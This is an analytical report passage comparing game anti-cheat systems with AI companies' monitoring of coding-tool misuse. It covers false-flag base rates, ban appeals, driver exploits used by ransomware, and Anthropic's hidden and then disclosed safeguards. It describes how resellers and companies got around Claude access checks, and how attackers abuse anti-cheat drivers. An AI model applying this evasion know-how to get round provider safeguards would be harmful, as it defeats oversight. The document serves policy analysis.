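Publishers have better data than outside researchers, but they also have a reason to reassure their players. EA reports monthly on Javelin, the kernel-level anti-cheat software for its shooter Battlefield 6. EA's main measure is the share of matches that at least one cheater spoiled. *Battlefield 6 - Anticheat Update - Season 1*, by the community manager EA_Leeuw, put that share at about 2% soon after the game's release in October 2025.

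The table's figures for January, April, May and June come from EA's reports. Later figures come from *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* and *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (both Kicevski, 2026). EA changed its definition at the end of August, so the last two rows aren't fully comparable with the others.

| Month in 2026 | Affected matches, start of month | Affected matches, end of month | Attempts blocked |
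|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.38% | 3.60% | 384,918 |
| April | 2.39% | 4.68% | 168,568 |
| May | 4.81% | 5.09% | 218,695 |
| June | 5.52% | 6.59% | 226,592 |
| August | 4.64% | 3.24% | Not given |
| September | 3.51% | 3.41% | 439,945 |

May is the most informative month, because EA held back several new checks and switched them all on together on the 12th. Cheaters affected 5.61% of matches the day before and 3.14% by the 19th. Cheat makers then adapted, and by the end of the month the figure was back up to 5.09%, so about four-fifths of the checks' effect had disappeared in less than two weeks.

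Cheaters were able to adapt partly because EA had relaxed one hardware requirement for legitimate players whose computers couldn't meet it through no fault of their own. Enforcing the requirement would affect about 1.24% of active accounts. EA said most of these were cheating but accepted that some were not, so it worked with manufacturers on repairs and showed warnings for several weeks before it began blocking anyone. EA acknowledged that the delay let cheating rise slightly.

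PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* asked how a publisher can count cheaters it hasn't caught. EA says it counts suspects as well as confirmed cheaters, so the rate is an estimate. EA also revises the rate as evidence comes in, and it cut the figure for 31 December from 3.09% to 2.28%. Better detection can raise the rate. EA attributed part of January's rise to its new ability to detect six cheats designed to avoid attention.

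The count of blocked attempts is no easier to interpret. One person can make many attempts, and a low number could mean that fewer people tried to cheat or that the software missed more of them. April had the fewest blocked attempts in the table, but the share of affected matches nearly doubled. EA also said in September that 107 of the 111 cheat products and sellers it was tracking had run into trouble, but it counted even a single detection notice or broken feature as trouble.

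Activision published more impressive numbers for the October 2025 trial of Call of Duty: Black Ops 7. According to Pure Xbox's *Activision Lays Into Black Ops 7 Hackers* (2025), the company said it had stopped 97% of cheaters within 30 minutes of their first sign-in, that fewer than 1% of cheating attempts reached a match, and that it had helped close more than 40 cheat developers and resellers. PCGamesN's *Less than 1% of Black Ops 7 beta cheaters* makes clear that the 97% refers to cheaters whom Activision detected, so it measures how quickly the software stopped them and leaves out anyone it missed. A short trial also gave cheat makers little time to adapt, and EA's figures for May show how much can change in two weeks.

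### Casual cheaters and funded organisations

A game publisher can do well without catching every cheater. If cheats become expensive and unreliable enough, most tempted players will play fairly, and matches will be tolerable. The cheats in the Birmingham study cost between $10 and $240 a month, which is enough to put off a teenager.

An AI laboratory that wants millions of answers from Claude could easily pay such a sum. A reseller can also spread the cost of evasion over its customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $100,000 a year to keep evading a check. No individual programmer would pay that for a cheap subscription, but a reseller with 5,000 customers could cover it by charging each about $1.67 more a month. Resellers compete on price, so the extra cost might still drive some of them out. The lesson from games therefore applies better to small resellers than to large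 laboratories.

The technical conditions are also less favourable to AI companies than to game companies. Collins and colleagues assumed that cheat buyers run an unmodified copy of Windows, because a seller with thousands of customers needs a product that is easy to install. That assumption gives kernel-level software its advantage. An organisation with its own engineers and computers isn't limited to what ordinary customers can install, so the results for games probably overstate how well a similar check would work against it. Claude Code's client also runs with the user's ordinary rights, without the kernel access that most of the stronger anti-cheat software had.

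Bans are also a weaker threat to distillers than to game players, because distillers treat accounts as disposable. A player who loses an account may lose years of progress, and a hardware ban can mean buying new parts.

Some evasion didn't involve the check. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarised a Financial Times investigation in July 2026. The investigation found that Ant, the Chinese financial technology company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. The hidden check would have ignored an engineer who connected directly to Anthropic. The article also lists computer time zones among the signals Anthropic monitors.

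The check was in Claude Code during much of Alibaba's campaign, the largest known. The evidence doesn't show whether the check failed or exposed Alibaba.

Anthropic has not published results from the check, so nobody outside the company knows whether Alibaba's requests carried the mark. Even if they did, a check that only reports could still have been useful without stopping the campaign, which might have been larger without it. To show whether the check catches the right people, Anthropic would have to say how many accounts the check marked, how many of those Anthropic confirmed as misuse through other evidence, and how many it had not already identified from its servers.

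### Why most flags can be wrong

A check can be fairly accurate and still flag mostly innocent people if misuse is rare. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose 1,000,000 people use a coding agent through gateways and 1% of them, or 10,000, are misusing it. A check that detects 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would catch 9,000 misusers, miss 1,000, and flag 49,500 legitimate users. Only about 15% of the 58,500 people flagged would be misusers.

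The result looks odd because the 90% detected and the 5% wrongly flagged are shares of groups of very different sizes. Legitimate users outnumber misusers 99 to 1, so 5% of legitimate users is more people than 90% of misusers.

Before the check, the odds that a given user is a misuser are 1 to 99. The check flags 90% of misusers and 5% of legitimate users, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. If a second signal that is equally accurate and independent of the first also flags the user, the odds multiply by 18 again, to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%.

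The table shows how the outcome changes with the assumptions. In the rows with two signals, the company acts only when both are present.

| Invented case, with 1,000,000 gateway users | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 1% misusing | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Two independent signals, 1% misusing | 8,100 | 2,475 | 77% |
| Two signals, but half of those wrongly flagged by one also trip the other | 8,100 | 24,750 | 25% |
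| One signal, 20% misusing | 180,000 | 40,000 | 82% |
| One signal that wrongly flags only 0.1%, 1% misusing | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

Requiring a second independent signal before flagging a user cuts wrong flags by 95%, but the company then misses 1,900 misusers instead of 1,000. Most of the reduction in wrong flags disappears if the same innocent circumstance can set off both signals.

The hidden check used two signals, the gateway's address and the time zone, which were probably not independent. A programmer in Vancouver who works closely with a supplier in Shanghai might keep a laptop on Shanghai time and use a gateway hosted by a Chinese cloud company, so one ordinary business relationship would produce both signals. Other kinds of evidence would help more, such as payment details shared with accounts already banned for fraud, or a pattern of requests typical of distillation. Anthropic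 can collect both on its servers without relying on the client.

The fourth row may be the best argument for the check. Anthropic was looking at a selected group of users, and nearly all customers of a service that openly resells Claude are breaking Anthropic's rules. But the longer of Anthropic's two lists also included Chinese internet companies and cloud services, which may host gateways for many kinds of customer. Anthropic would have received the same mark for a notorious reseller as for an ordinary cloud company, and so would have lost information that could have separated likely misusers from everyone else.

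Anti-cheat software often looks for the cheat program itself, and finding a known one running alongside the game is strong evidence of cheating. A Chinese time zone or an unusual gateway is weaker evidence of misuse, because people who aren't misusing the tool can have them too.

Game publishers make the same kind of mistake when they rely on indirect evidence. In August, EA noticed that its estimate of cheating was rising without any matching change in the known cheats. The estimate was rising because players were reporting skilled, legitimate opponents, especially those who spent most of their time in vehicles. One account had reported nearly every player in every match it played. In *Battlefield 6 - Anticheat Update - Season 4* (2026), EA says it uses reports to direct investigations and never punishes an account on reports alone, however many there are. Its estimate now excludes players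 who are often reported but repeatedly pass manual review and never trigger another signal.

How many wrong flags a company can accept depends on what it does when someone is flagged. If it only looks more closely at its own records, 49,500 wrong flags waste a lot of work but do little harm to users. If it demands identity documents, 49,500 legitimate users have to hand over sensitive information or lose the service. If it closes accounts immediately, five of every six people who lose their accounts are innocent.

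### Suspensions and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many owners appeal, and how many bans it overturns. The table uses its reports for the second half of 2024, the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The number of bans for late 2025 comes from the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which quotes an Anthropic page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
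|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Even in 2026, Anthropic overturned fewer than four bans in every thousand. That figure would match the error rate only if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and some people give up or never learn that they can appeal. Many of the banned accounts may also have belonged to fraudulent networks, whose operators have little reason to appeal. Counting those accounts would make the error rate look lower than it is for ordinary customers.

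The rough tripling of the success rate of appeals is more worrying. It suggests that faster enforcement caught more legitimate users, though other explanations are possible, such as a more generous review process. None of this can be traced to the hidden check, because Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by cause and the check was live for only half of the period.

One ban can affect many people. According to the same blog post, whole companies have lost access to Claude. Gateways make this more likely, because every developer behind one may be using the same credential. If Anthropic suspends the account because of one developer's conduct, or because it mistakes the gateway for a reseller's, every developer behind it loses access.

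OpenAI had a public problem with wrong flags in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) described the model as the company's most capable yet at cybersecurity, and OpenAI added automated classifiers to detect signs of cyberattack. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that when a classifier flagged a conversation as suspicious, OpenAI sent the request to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. After repeated flags, it could reroute everything the user sent.

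Some users found out that they had been switched to an older model only because the answers got worse. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying customer wrote that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different to use on 12 February. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that the older model was answering, even though they had already verified their identity with OpenAI. Vaughan found dozens of reports in Codex's public code repository of users being wrongly flagged. A bug appears to have caused part of the problem, and OpenAI seems to have fixed it quickly.

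OpenAI let affected users regain access by verifying their identity. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted its promise to add notices telling users when it switched them to another model, and by late April Vaughan described such a notice as part of the product. OpenAI may temporarily limit access for developers who build on its models directly while it reviews suspicious activity, according to the current rules in its *Cybersecurity checks*.

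These flags came from classifiers that analyse the content of requests, not from code that inspects the user's computer. Moving a check to the server therefore doesn't eliminate wrong flags, even though the server has the full text. Defending a system can involve nearly the same work as attacking it, so the text alone may not reveal a user's purpose.

The complaints continued after February. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer described running into OpenAI's automated enforcement while building a tool that let a company's users export their own records. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, another developer said they had been making a web page editor. Both reports come from the affected users, and neither thread shows what OpenAI's systems detected.

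Players make similar complaints, which are just as hard to check. Mein-MMO reported that some people banned during the Black Ops 7 trial insisted they had never cheated, but cheaters often say the same. In an earlier, clearer case, Activision acknowledged in October 2024 that someone had found a way to turn its anti-cheat software against legitimate Call of Duty players. The company said that only a small number had been affected and that it had restored their accounts.

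Anthropic's customers can appeal a ban by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* also explains how members of a suspended organisation can request a review, and gives an email address for disputing a warning. It says replies are taking longer than normal. Most banned customers can still export their data, but someone who depends on Claude Code for work may lose days or weeks even if the appeal succeeds.

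An appeal is also of limited use to people who don't know what they are accused of. EA's software names the forbidden program when a player tries to start the game, so the player can close it or explain why it is there. Some players use such programs because of a disability, and EA lists accessible controllers that it allows. OpenAI's appeal form leads to a review, but the developer of the web page editor was told that details of the detection may not be available. A developer who never learns which part of a project caused a warning can't explain to the reviewer why that part was harmless, and may set off the same warning again.

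## Whether monitoring software makes computers less secure

Monitoring can harm people the company never flags by making their computers easier to attack. All software has flaws, so a monitor should be judged by how much risk it adds to that of the software already on the machine. It can add risk in three ways.

A monitor often needs more access than an ordinary program, and a mistake in its code can give an attacker that access. Many monitors also take instructions from the company's server. Someone who breaks into that server, or an employee who abuses it, may be able to control thousands of machines at once. A monitor that collects sensitive data also creates another copy of it, which can leak.

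The best documented cases come from music and games, where companies have been putting enforcement code on customers' machines for more than 20 years.

### Sony BMG's copy protection

In 2005, the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed software on Windows computers to limit how often people could copy the songs. The company shipped more than 12 million of these discs and sold about 7 million, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles CD Rootkit Charges* (2007). The number of computers affected isn't known, because many buyers would have played the discs only on a stereo.

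One version of Sony BMG's software, XCP, hid itself from Windows as a rootkit does. Malicious programs could use the same hiding place to escape security software, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007). Attackers soon began writing malware that the software would conceal, according to Digital Trends' *Sony BMG Settles DRM Case with FTC*. Another version, MediaMax 5.0, had a flaw that could let someone with physical access and a limited account take full control of the computer.

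Neither version appeared in the Windows list of installed programs, and Sony BMG didn't make a removal tool readily available. Some people damaged their computers trying to remove XCP. Researchers at Princeton University found that Sony BMG's first online uninstaller left a security hole that let any web page install software on the computer.

The FTC charged Sony BMG with unfair practices for installing insecure software without adequate notice and consent, and for giving people no reasonable way to find and remove it. It also brought deception charges, partly because a media player on many of the company's CDs secretly reported which artists people listened to. "Consumers' computers belong to them," FTC chairman Deborah Platt Majoras said in the agency's *CDs’ Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*.

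Under the settlement, announced in January 2007, Sony BMG had to get consent before installing such software, stop hiding it, and provide a working way to remove it. It also had to supply free repair tools for two years and pay up to $150 towards each damaged computer. The company admitted no violation in the FTC's final *Decision and Order* (2007). Kaplan reported in *Sony BMG settles with FTC* that it had already agreed to pay $4.25 million to 39 states.

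The Los Angeles Times' *Rootkits Be Gone* (2007) argued that the ban on hiding copy protection would make it much easier for hackers to find and defeat. That may be true, but XCP's concealment was itself the security hole. By contrast, hiding Claude Code's check did not alter the operating system or give other programs anywhere to hide.

### An anti-cheat company that mined bitcoin

ESEA, an American company, charged players $6.95 a month to play Counter-Strike and other shooters on servers protected by its anti-cheat software. The software had full administrative access to players' computers. It took screenshots automatically, and staff could use it to view and upload any file, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's 2013 *Complaint*.

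New Jersey alleged that ESEA went further that April by adding hidden code that recorded which programs people ran, even when they had turned the anti-cheat software off. If players tried to unload the code, ESEA's software was programmed to load it again. From 12 to 30 April, the software also mined bitcoin on players' graphics processors. It mined only while they were away from their computers, which it judged partly from the mouse movements ESEA was already tracking.

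The mining used about 14,000 computers and earned about $3,500, or 25 cents per computer, according to the Washington Examiner's *N.J. AG reaches $1 million settlement with gaming company* (2013). GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey* reports that a player who had examined the software exposed the mining in a post on ESEA's forum on 1 May. The state also alleged that employees had copied files from players' machines at least several times.

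ESEA agreed to a $1 million settlement but had to pay only $325,000 if it followed the terms for ten years. The company could no longer install code, open files or monitor anyone without explicit permission and clear notice. It also had to publish a detailed list of the data it collected and submit to independent privacy and security audits. The first audit report would cover 90 days, with further reports every two years for a decade.

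ESEA and its co-founder denied the state's allegations, and the company told PCGamesN that the state's announcement reflected a "deep misunderstanding" of what had happened. No court tested the details. But the company referred to a "Bitcoin incident", so the dispute was more about responsibility and scale than about whether mining took place.

ESEA's own staff already had the access they needed, so no outsider had to break in, and flawless code would not have prevented what happened. The state alleged that the company had put no limits on how two of them used that access.

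### Drivers that attackers can borrow

In September 2016, Capcom updated its fighting game Street Fighter V with a driver, software that runs in the kernel. Capcom meant it to stop players from cheating and from "illicitly gaining in-game currency", in the company's words as quoted by Vice. The driver disabled some of Windows' security features, according to bit-tech's *Capcom bundles backdoor with Street Fighter V update* (2016). Any other program on the computer could also use it to get kernel-level control.

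Unlike Claude Code's check, this was a back door in the strict sense, although Capcom seems to have created it by mistake. Players noticed almost immediately. Capcom apologised and withdrew the update's security measures on 24 September, but the driver stayed on players' machines. Uninstalling the game did not remove it, according to PC Gamer's *Capcom promises Street Fighter 5 rollback after "rootkit" discovered*. Players had to delete the file themselves until Capcom issued another update to do it. Vazquez (2016) reported that update on 1 October in *Capcom Issues Street Fighter V Update To Delete 'Capcom.sys' File*.

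When Capcom withdrew the measures, nobody had reported a compromised computer, according to GameGrin's *Capcom Accidentally Compromised PCs Belonging to Street Fighter V Players*.

In late July 2022, criminals used the anti-cheat driver for the role-playing game Genshin Impact to shut down the antivirus software on an organisation's network. They then ran ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment. The security company Trend Micro described the attack in *Ransomware Actor Abuses Genshin Impact Anti-Cheat Driver to Kill Antivirus*.

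The attackers brought their own copy of the driver, so the victim didn't need to have the game. Windows accepted the driver because it carried a valid signature. The attackers were already in the network and had taken over administrator accounts before they used the driver to switch off the protection that might have stopped the ransomware. Security specialists call this technique "bring your own vulnerable driver".

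A researcher had earlier reported the problem to the game's developer, miHoYo, which did not accept that it was a vulnerability and had not fixed it by the time of the attack. A fix would have helped only partly, because attackers could have kept using old copies of the driver. Revoking the signature was also awkward, since the driver was a legitimate product and nobody appeared to have stolen the signing key.

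Users' consent does not easily justify this kind of harm. A player may accept some risk in return for fairer matches, but the organisation that lost its files did not agree to that risk. No regulator is known to have taken action over either driver. Authorities acted against Sony BMG and ESEA after the companies hid software from customers or misused their computers, whereas Capcom and miHoYo had released badly designed code for a purpose they were fairly open about.

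The same thing happened with Tower of Fantasy, a game by Hotta Studio. In October 2025, the US National Vulnerability Database recorded a flaw in the game's anti-cheat driver that lets an ordinary program shut down any other, including security software (*CVE-2025-61155 Detail*, 2025). According to Sophos' *Gold Embrace*, the criminal group Interlock built a tool that exploits this flaw and runs it immediately before encrypting a victim's files.

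Interlock's targets included schools or other education organisations in the United States and Britain, according to SC Media's *Interlock ransomware bolsters stealth in new attacks*, which cites an analysis by the security company Fortinet. *CVE-2025-61155 and Interlock Ransomware* (Beardslee, 2026) adds healthcare and defence organisations and reports that the group has claimed more than 60 victims since September 2024. The driver may have played a part in only some of those attacks.

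### How closely anti-cheat software resembles a rootkit

Players often call kernel-level anti-cheat software a rootkit. Dorner and Klausner (2024) tested this claim in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*. They took seven typical rootkit features from earlier research and gave each of four anti-cheat products one point for every feature it clearly had. They counted four or more points as "rootkit-like". For comparison, they scored Flame, a rootkit that Kaspersky Lab found in the Middle East in 2012.

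| Feature | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT | Vanguard | Flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides from or evades other software | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conceals its own code from analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starts with the computer | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allows remote access | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sends information out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates network traffic | No | No | No | No | Yes |
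| Is hard to remove completely | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

FACEIT, a platform for competitive matches, got the same score as Flame. But the scores measure resemblance rather than danger. Every feature counts equally, and several, such as concealing code from analysis, also hinder cheat sellers. The scoring doesn't cover programming flaws either, so a driver like Capcom's could score low and still leave a computer vulnerable to attack.

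FACEIT told players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that protects the kernel, so that it could monitor the computer better. Following that instruction made the computer less secure for everything else the player did on it, and FACEIT gave no guidance on undoing such changes after removing the software. It also required players to turn on other protections, including Secure Boot, which checks software as the computer starts. The net effect on security would depend on the computer's previous settings.

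BattlEye got its point for remote access partly because, when it suspects a player, its server sends more code to that player's computer, which runs the code and returns the results. This makes the software better at investigating, but it also means nobody can tell everything BattlEye might do by examining the installed program.

Riot's developers can remotely disable or uninstall Vanguard if they discover a severe vulnerability. Dorner and Klausner warn that an attacker who hijacked this feature could get access to the kernel. To do that, the attacker would have to be able to send more than a command to switch Vanguard off. The feature also has a clear safety benefit. Capcom could have used one like it in 2016, when its players had to delete a dangerous file by hand.

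### Where coding tools fall on this scale

Claude Code's hidden check added almost nothing to the program's attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can try to exploit. It added at most three bits to an existing request, and a gateway operator who read them would learn nothing useful for breaking in.

The hidden code harmed security indirectly. A security team that finds scrambled lists and an undocumented signal in a program has to treat them as possible signs of malware until it can rule that out. The more often legitimate companies hide code like this, the harder it is for defenders to distinguish it from an intruder's.

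Remote configuration adds more risk. Someone who took over Anthropic's system for changing clients' settings could alter the behaviour of many clients at once, without releasing a new version that outside researchers could compare with the last. A coding agent can also run commands and read credentials, so a change to its permissions could do far more damage than a change to a weather app. The client's prompts about dangerous changes offer some protection.

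There is no evidence that anyone has hijacked this channel or that Anthropic has misused it. The possibility still deserves attention because the people who abused ESEA's access already worked there. Mistakes can also cause harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to its kernel-level software and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Claude Code's client doesn't run in the kernel, so a similar mistake would be unlikely to crash the whole machine.

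A flaw found by the security company Check Point and published in early 2026 allowed a malicious project to redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server through a single setting. This could happen before the user had agreed to trust the project, and it could expose the user's API key. Anthropic fixed the flaw. The setting came from the project's files, not Anthropic's servers, so this was not a failure of remote configuration, but Anthropic's enterprise controls can change the same setting remotely.

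Uploading whole repositories creates the largest store of sensitive data. Grok Build and ZCode did this for purposes other than detecting misuse, but a monitor that collected the same files would carry the same risk. A project's history can contain passwords that developers deleted from the code but never changed, so they still work. Anyone who broke into a server holding thousands of these repositories could use such passwords to attack the companies that owned the code.

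ferstar (2026) found in *Inside ZCode* that the ZCode client encrypted each archive with a key that only Z.ai's server could recover, and was designed to upload the archive directly to Alibaba's cloud storage. A thief who took only the archive, from the user's disk or from that storage, could not have read it. The encryption did not protect the archive from Z.ai itself, or from an attacker who got into the system that held Z.ai's keys.

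ferstar concluded that the only purpose of this design was to let the server read the user's code whenever it wanted. The design did make that possible, but it doesn't establish what Z.ai intended to do with the code. The archive on ferstar's machine was still waiting after 564 failed attempts to upload it. Beside it was an unencrypted list of the names of the files in a snapshot, which could itself tell a thief something about a confidential project.

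Z.ai's assurance that it destroyed uploaded data wouldn't cover files left on users' disks. Claude Code also stores session records there in plain text, which could reveal source code to someone who stole the computer or infected it with malware.

The table gives a rough comparison of the added risk.

| | Flaw in privileged code | Remote control | Sensitive data that could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
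| Claude Code's hidden check | Almost none | None | Very little |
| Remote configuration of a coding agent | Low, since the client has only the user's rights | High if someone seizes or misuses it | Low in itself |
| Whole-repository uploads | Low | Moderate, since the server takes part in each upload | Very high |
| Kernel-level anti-cheat software | High | Varies by product | Moderate: hardware identifiers and lists of running programs |

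A coding agent can be dangerous even with low privileges. An attacker needs kernel access to disable antivirus software as the ransomware groups did, but can steal a developer's source code and passwords with only the developer's own rights. If the developer can publish software, the attacker may also be able to reach that software's users.

### What vetting and a smaller kernel can fix

Defenders of monitoring software can reply that the industry has learned from these cases. Microsoft requires approved signatures and keeps a list of known vulnerable drivers to block. Since the CrowdStrike crash, it has been working with security companies to move their products out of the kernel, and in June 2025 it announced a preview of the tools they would need.

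These measures help, but the drivers from Genshin Impact and Tower of Fantasy were both signed. A signature confirms who released a driver and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is free of flaws. The block list works only after someone has discovered a problem, and Interlock was using the Tower of Fantasy flaw before a fix was available (a "zero-day").

In August 2026, Check Point described how attackers could use a driver from Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to delete other security software, according to SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender’s own driver* (2026). The technique requires administrator rights, so Microsoft did not consider an immediate fix necessary, and nobody had seen criminals use it.

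Attackers can also use many drivers that have nothing to do with monitoring. A program called Lunex uses one from the chip maker AMD to disable security monitoring before it steals passwords and cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News' *Lunex Stealer Abuses AMD Driver to Disable Security Monitoring* (2026). This partly supports the defenders, because abolishing anti-cheat drivers would not end such attacks. But each new flawed driver gives attackers another option that Microsoft's list may not yet cover.

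Riot has the best claim to have improved security. Two of its employees discovered that some motherboards reported a memory protection as active when it wasn't. An attacker with physical access could have plugged in a device and read or changed the memory before Windows loaded its defences. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) lists ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI as affected, and manufacturers began releasing fixes.

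Vanguard stops Valorant from starting on vulnerable machines, according to TechRadar's *Motherboards from Gigabyte, MSI, ASUS, ASRock at risk from new UEFI flaw*. That gives players a strong reason to install an update they might otherwise ignore. Riot had its own reason to look for the flaw, since cheaters can exploit it too, but the fix also protects people who have never played its games.

Riot has also changed Vanguard so that it can load only when needed on Windows 11 machines that run a recent version of the system and meet six security requirements, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026). On such a machine, Vanguard would lose the point it gets for starting with the computer, and its score would drop to three, just below Dorner and Klausner's threshold. The driver would spend less time running, but a flaw in it would be just as serious while it was running.

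Moving software out of the kernel reduces the damage that a programming flaw can do. It does little about an employee who abuses remote access, or about a server full of customers' code. Coding agents already run outside the kernel, so Microsoft's work doesn't address most of their added risk. They also have no equivalent of Windows' driver approval, so a company can release a new client, or remotely change the settings of an existing one, without anyone outside the company reviewing it first.

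## Whether monitoring can be disclosed and still work

Since nobody outside the company reviews a coding agent's client before release, users depend on the company to tell them what it monitors. Companies object that disclosing the monitoring also informs the people they are trying to catch. The strength of that objection depends on how much the company would have to reveal.

### Three levels of disclosure

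A company can disclose its monitoring at three levels. At the first, it says only that it monitors. At the second, it also describes the kinds of data it uses and what may happen to someone it flags. At the third, it publishes the exact rules, such as which addresses trigger a flag. The table applies these levels to Claude Code's hidden check.

| Level | What Anthropic could have published | Value to ordinary users | Value to someone evading the check |
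|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The client looks for signs of resale and distillation | They can decide whether to install it | Little |
| Data and consequences | The client reports the type of gateway and whether the time zone is Chinese, and what Anthropic does with the report | They can explain an unusual setup or challenge a mistake | Some |
| Exact rules | Both lists, and how the client reports a match | Gateway operators can find out that they are listed by mistake | A great deal |

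The case for secrecy is weakest at the first level. Large resellers and distillers already know that Anthropic is looking for them, because it keeps closing their accounts. They also have engineers who can read the client's code, as Thereallo did. Most ordinary users can't read the code, so hiding the check's existence mainly prevents them from learning about it.

Secrecy at this level may still have some value. Claude Code's check ran for about three months before anyone exposed it, and a small reseller might never have looked for it. But targets who noticed the check earlier had no reason to tell anyone, so some may have been evading it before it was exposed.

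The second level is harder to judge because, if a check reads only two settings, naming them reveals most of how it works. A company could use a broader description, such as "network and location settings", but that would tell users less.

Secrecy is easiest to defend at the third level. Banks tell customers that they monitor payments for fraud, but they don't publish the amounts that trigger a review. But secret rules become less effective as people learn from who gets caught. Cheat makers for Battlefield 6 soon undid most of the effect of EA's new checks, and nothing suggests that EA had published how those checks worked.

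### The reversal over Claude Fable 5

The closest test came three weeks before the discovery in Claude Code, when Anthropic hid limits on Fable's help with developing frontier AI models. According to the original system card, published with the model on 9 June 2026 and quoted by Willison, Anthropic would make the model less effective by changing its instructions or internal workings. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

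These limits ran on Anthropic's servers, so they were not client-side monitoring. Anthropic had also disclosed much about them, including which subjects they covered and what happened to affected requests. But it didn't tell users when a limit applied to them. If the estimate was right, the limits affected 3 in every 10,000 requests, yet a user who got a poor answer about AI training couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened it or the model had made an ordinary mistake.

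Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic gave way late the next day, keeping the restriction but making it visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026, revised 11 June) says that in Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an older model, Claude Opus, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have the older model answer instead.

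Anthropic said in its apology that it had kept the safeguards hidden so it could release the model quickly with "very few false positives". It explained that hidden safeguards can be narrower, while visible ones take longer to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. In the full statement, which frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic also warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more wrong flags for a while.

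This is a better argument for secrecy than the usual one, because it identifies a way disclosure could hurt legitimate users. A company that can't rely on surprise may have to flag more requests, including harmless ones. Fable's other safeguards, which were visible from the start, give some idea of the problem. When Understanding AI's reporter asked the model "What is protein?", he or she was switched to the older model.

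Broad safeguards can be narrowed, however. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology-related switches to the older model by about 85% in its tests, and those safeguards stayed visible throughout. Anthropic has not published equivalent figures for the safeguard it had hidden. Outsiders would need the number of requests that safeguard flagged before and after 11 June, and the share it flagged wrongly, to tell whether the predicted downside materialised.

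Visibility also let outsiders measure the safeguards' effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when Opus answered the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures. Nobody could have made this comparison if the limit had been hidden. One developer who replied to Anthropic's statement likewise said that silent limits had made it impossible to compare test results.

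The change satisfied some critics more than others. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was within its power to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, but called the hidden limits the damaging part. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while hindering others, a complaint that notifying users doesn't address.

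### Blizzard's Warden

Game companies have had this argument since at least 2005, when the software engineer Greg Hoglund reverse-engineered Warden, the anti-cheat program in Blizzard's World of Warcraft. Warden compared the programs running on a player's computer with known cheats. It also read the titles of open windows, and Hoglund watched it pick up the email addresses of people he was messaging and the addresses of websites he had open.

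EFF called Warden spyware and "a massive invasion of privacy". Blizzard replied that it collected no personal information and that players had agreed to the monitoring in the licence terms. The licence, which few people read, did warn that Blizzard might monitor players' computers, but it didn't explain what Warden read, and Hoglund had to find that out himself.

In *Blizzard Entertainment Uses Spyware to Verify EULA Compliance*, Schneier (2005) thought Warden "pretty benign" but objected to its running without users' knowledge or consent, and worried about what the next company might do. In *Warcraft game maker in spying row*, Ward (2005) found that players had known about Warden for some time and that many accepted it if it reduced cheating. A spokesman for one group of players supported Blizzard's software but said most members were concerned that it could read text from other programs.

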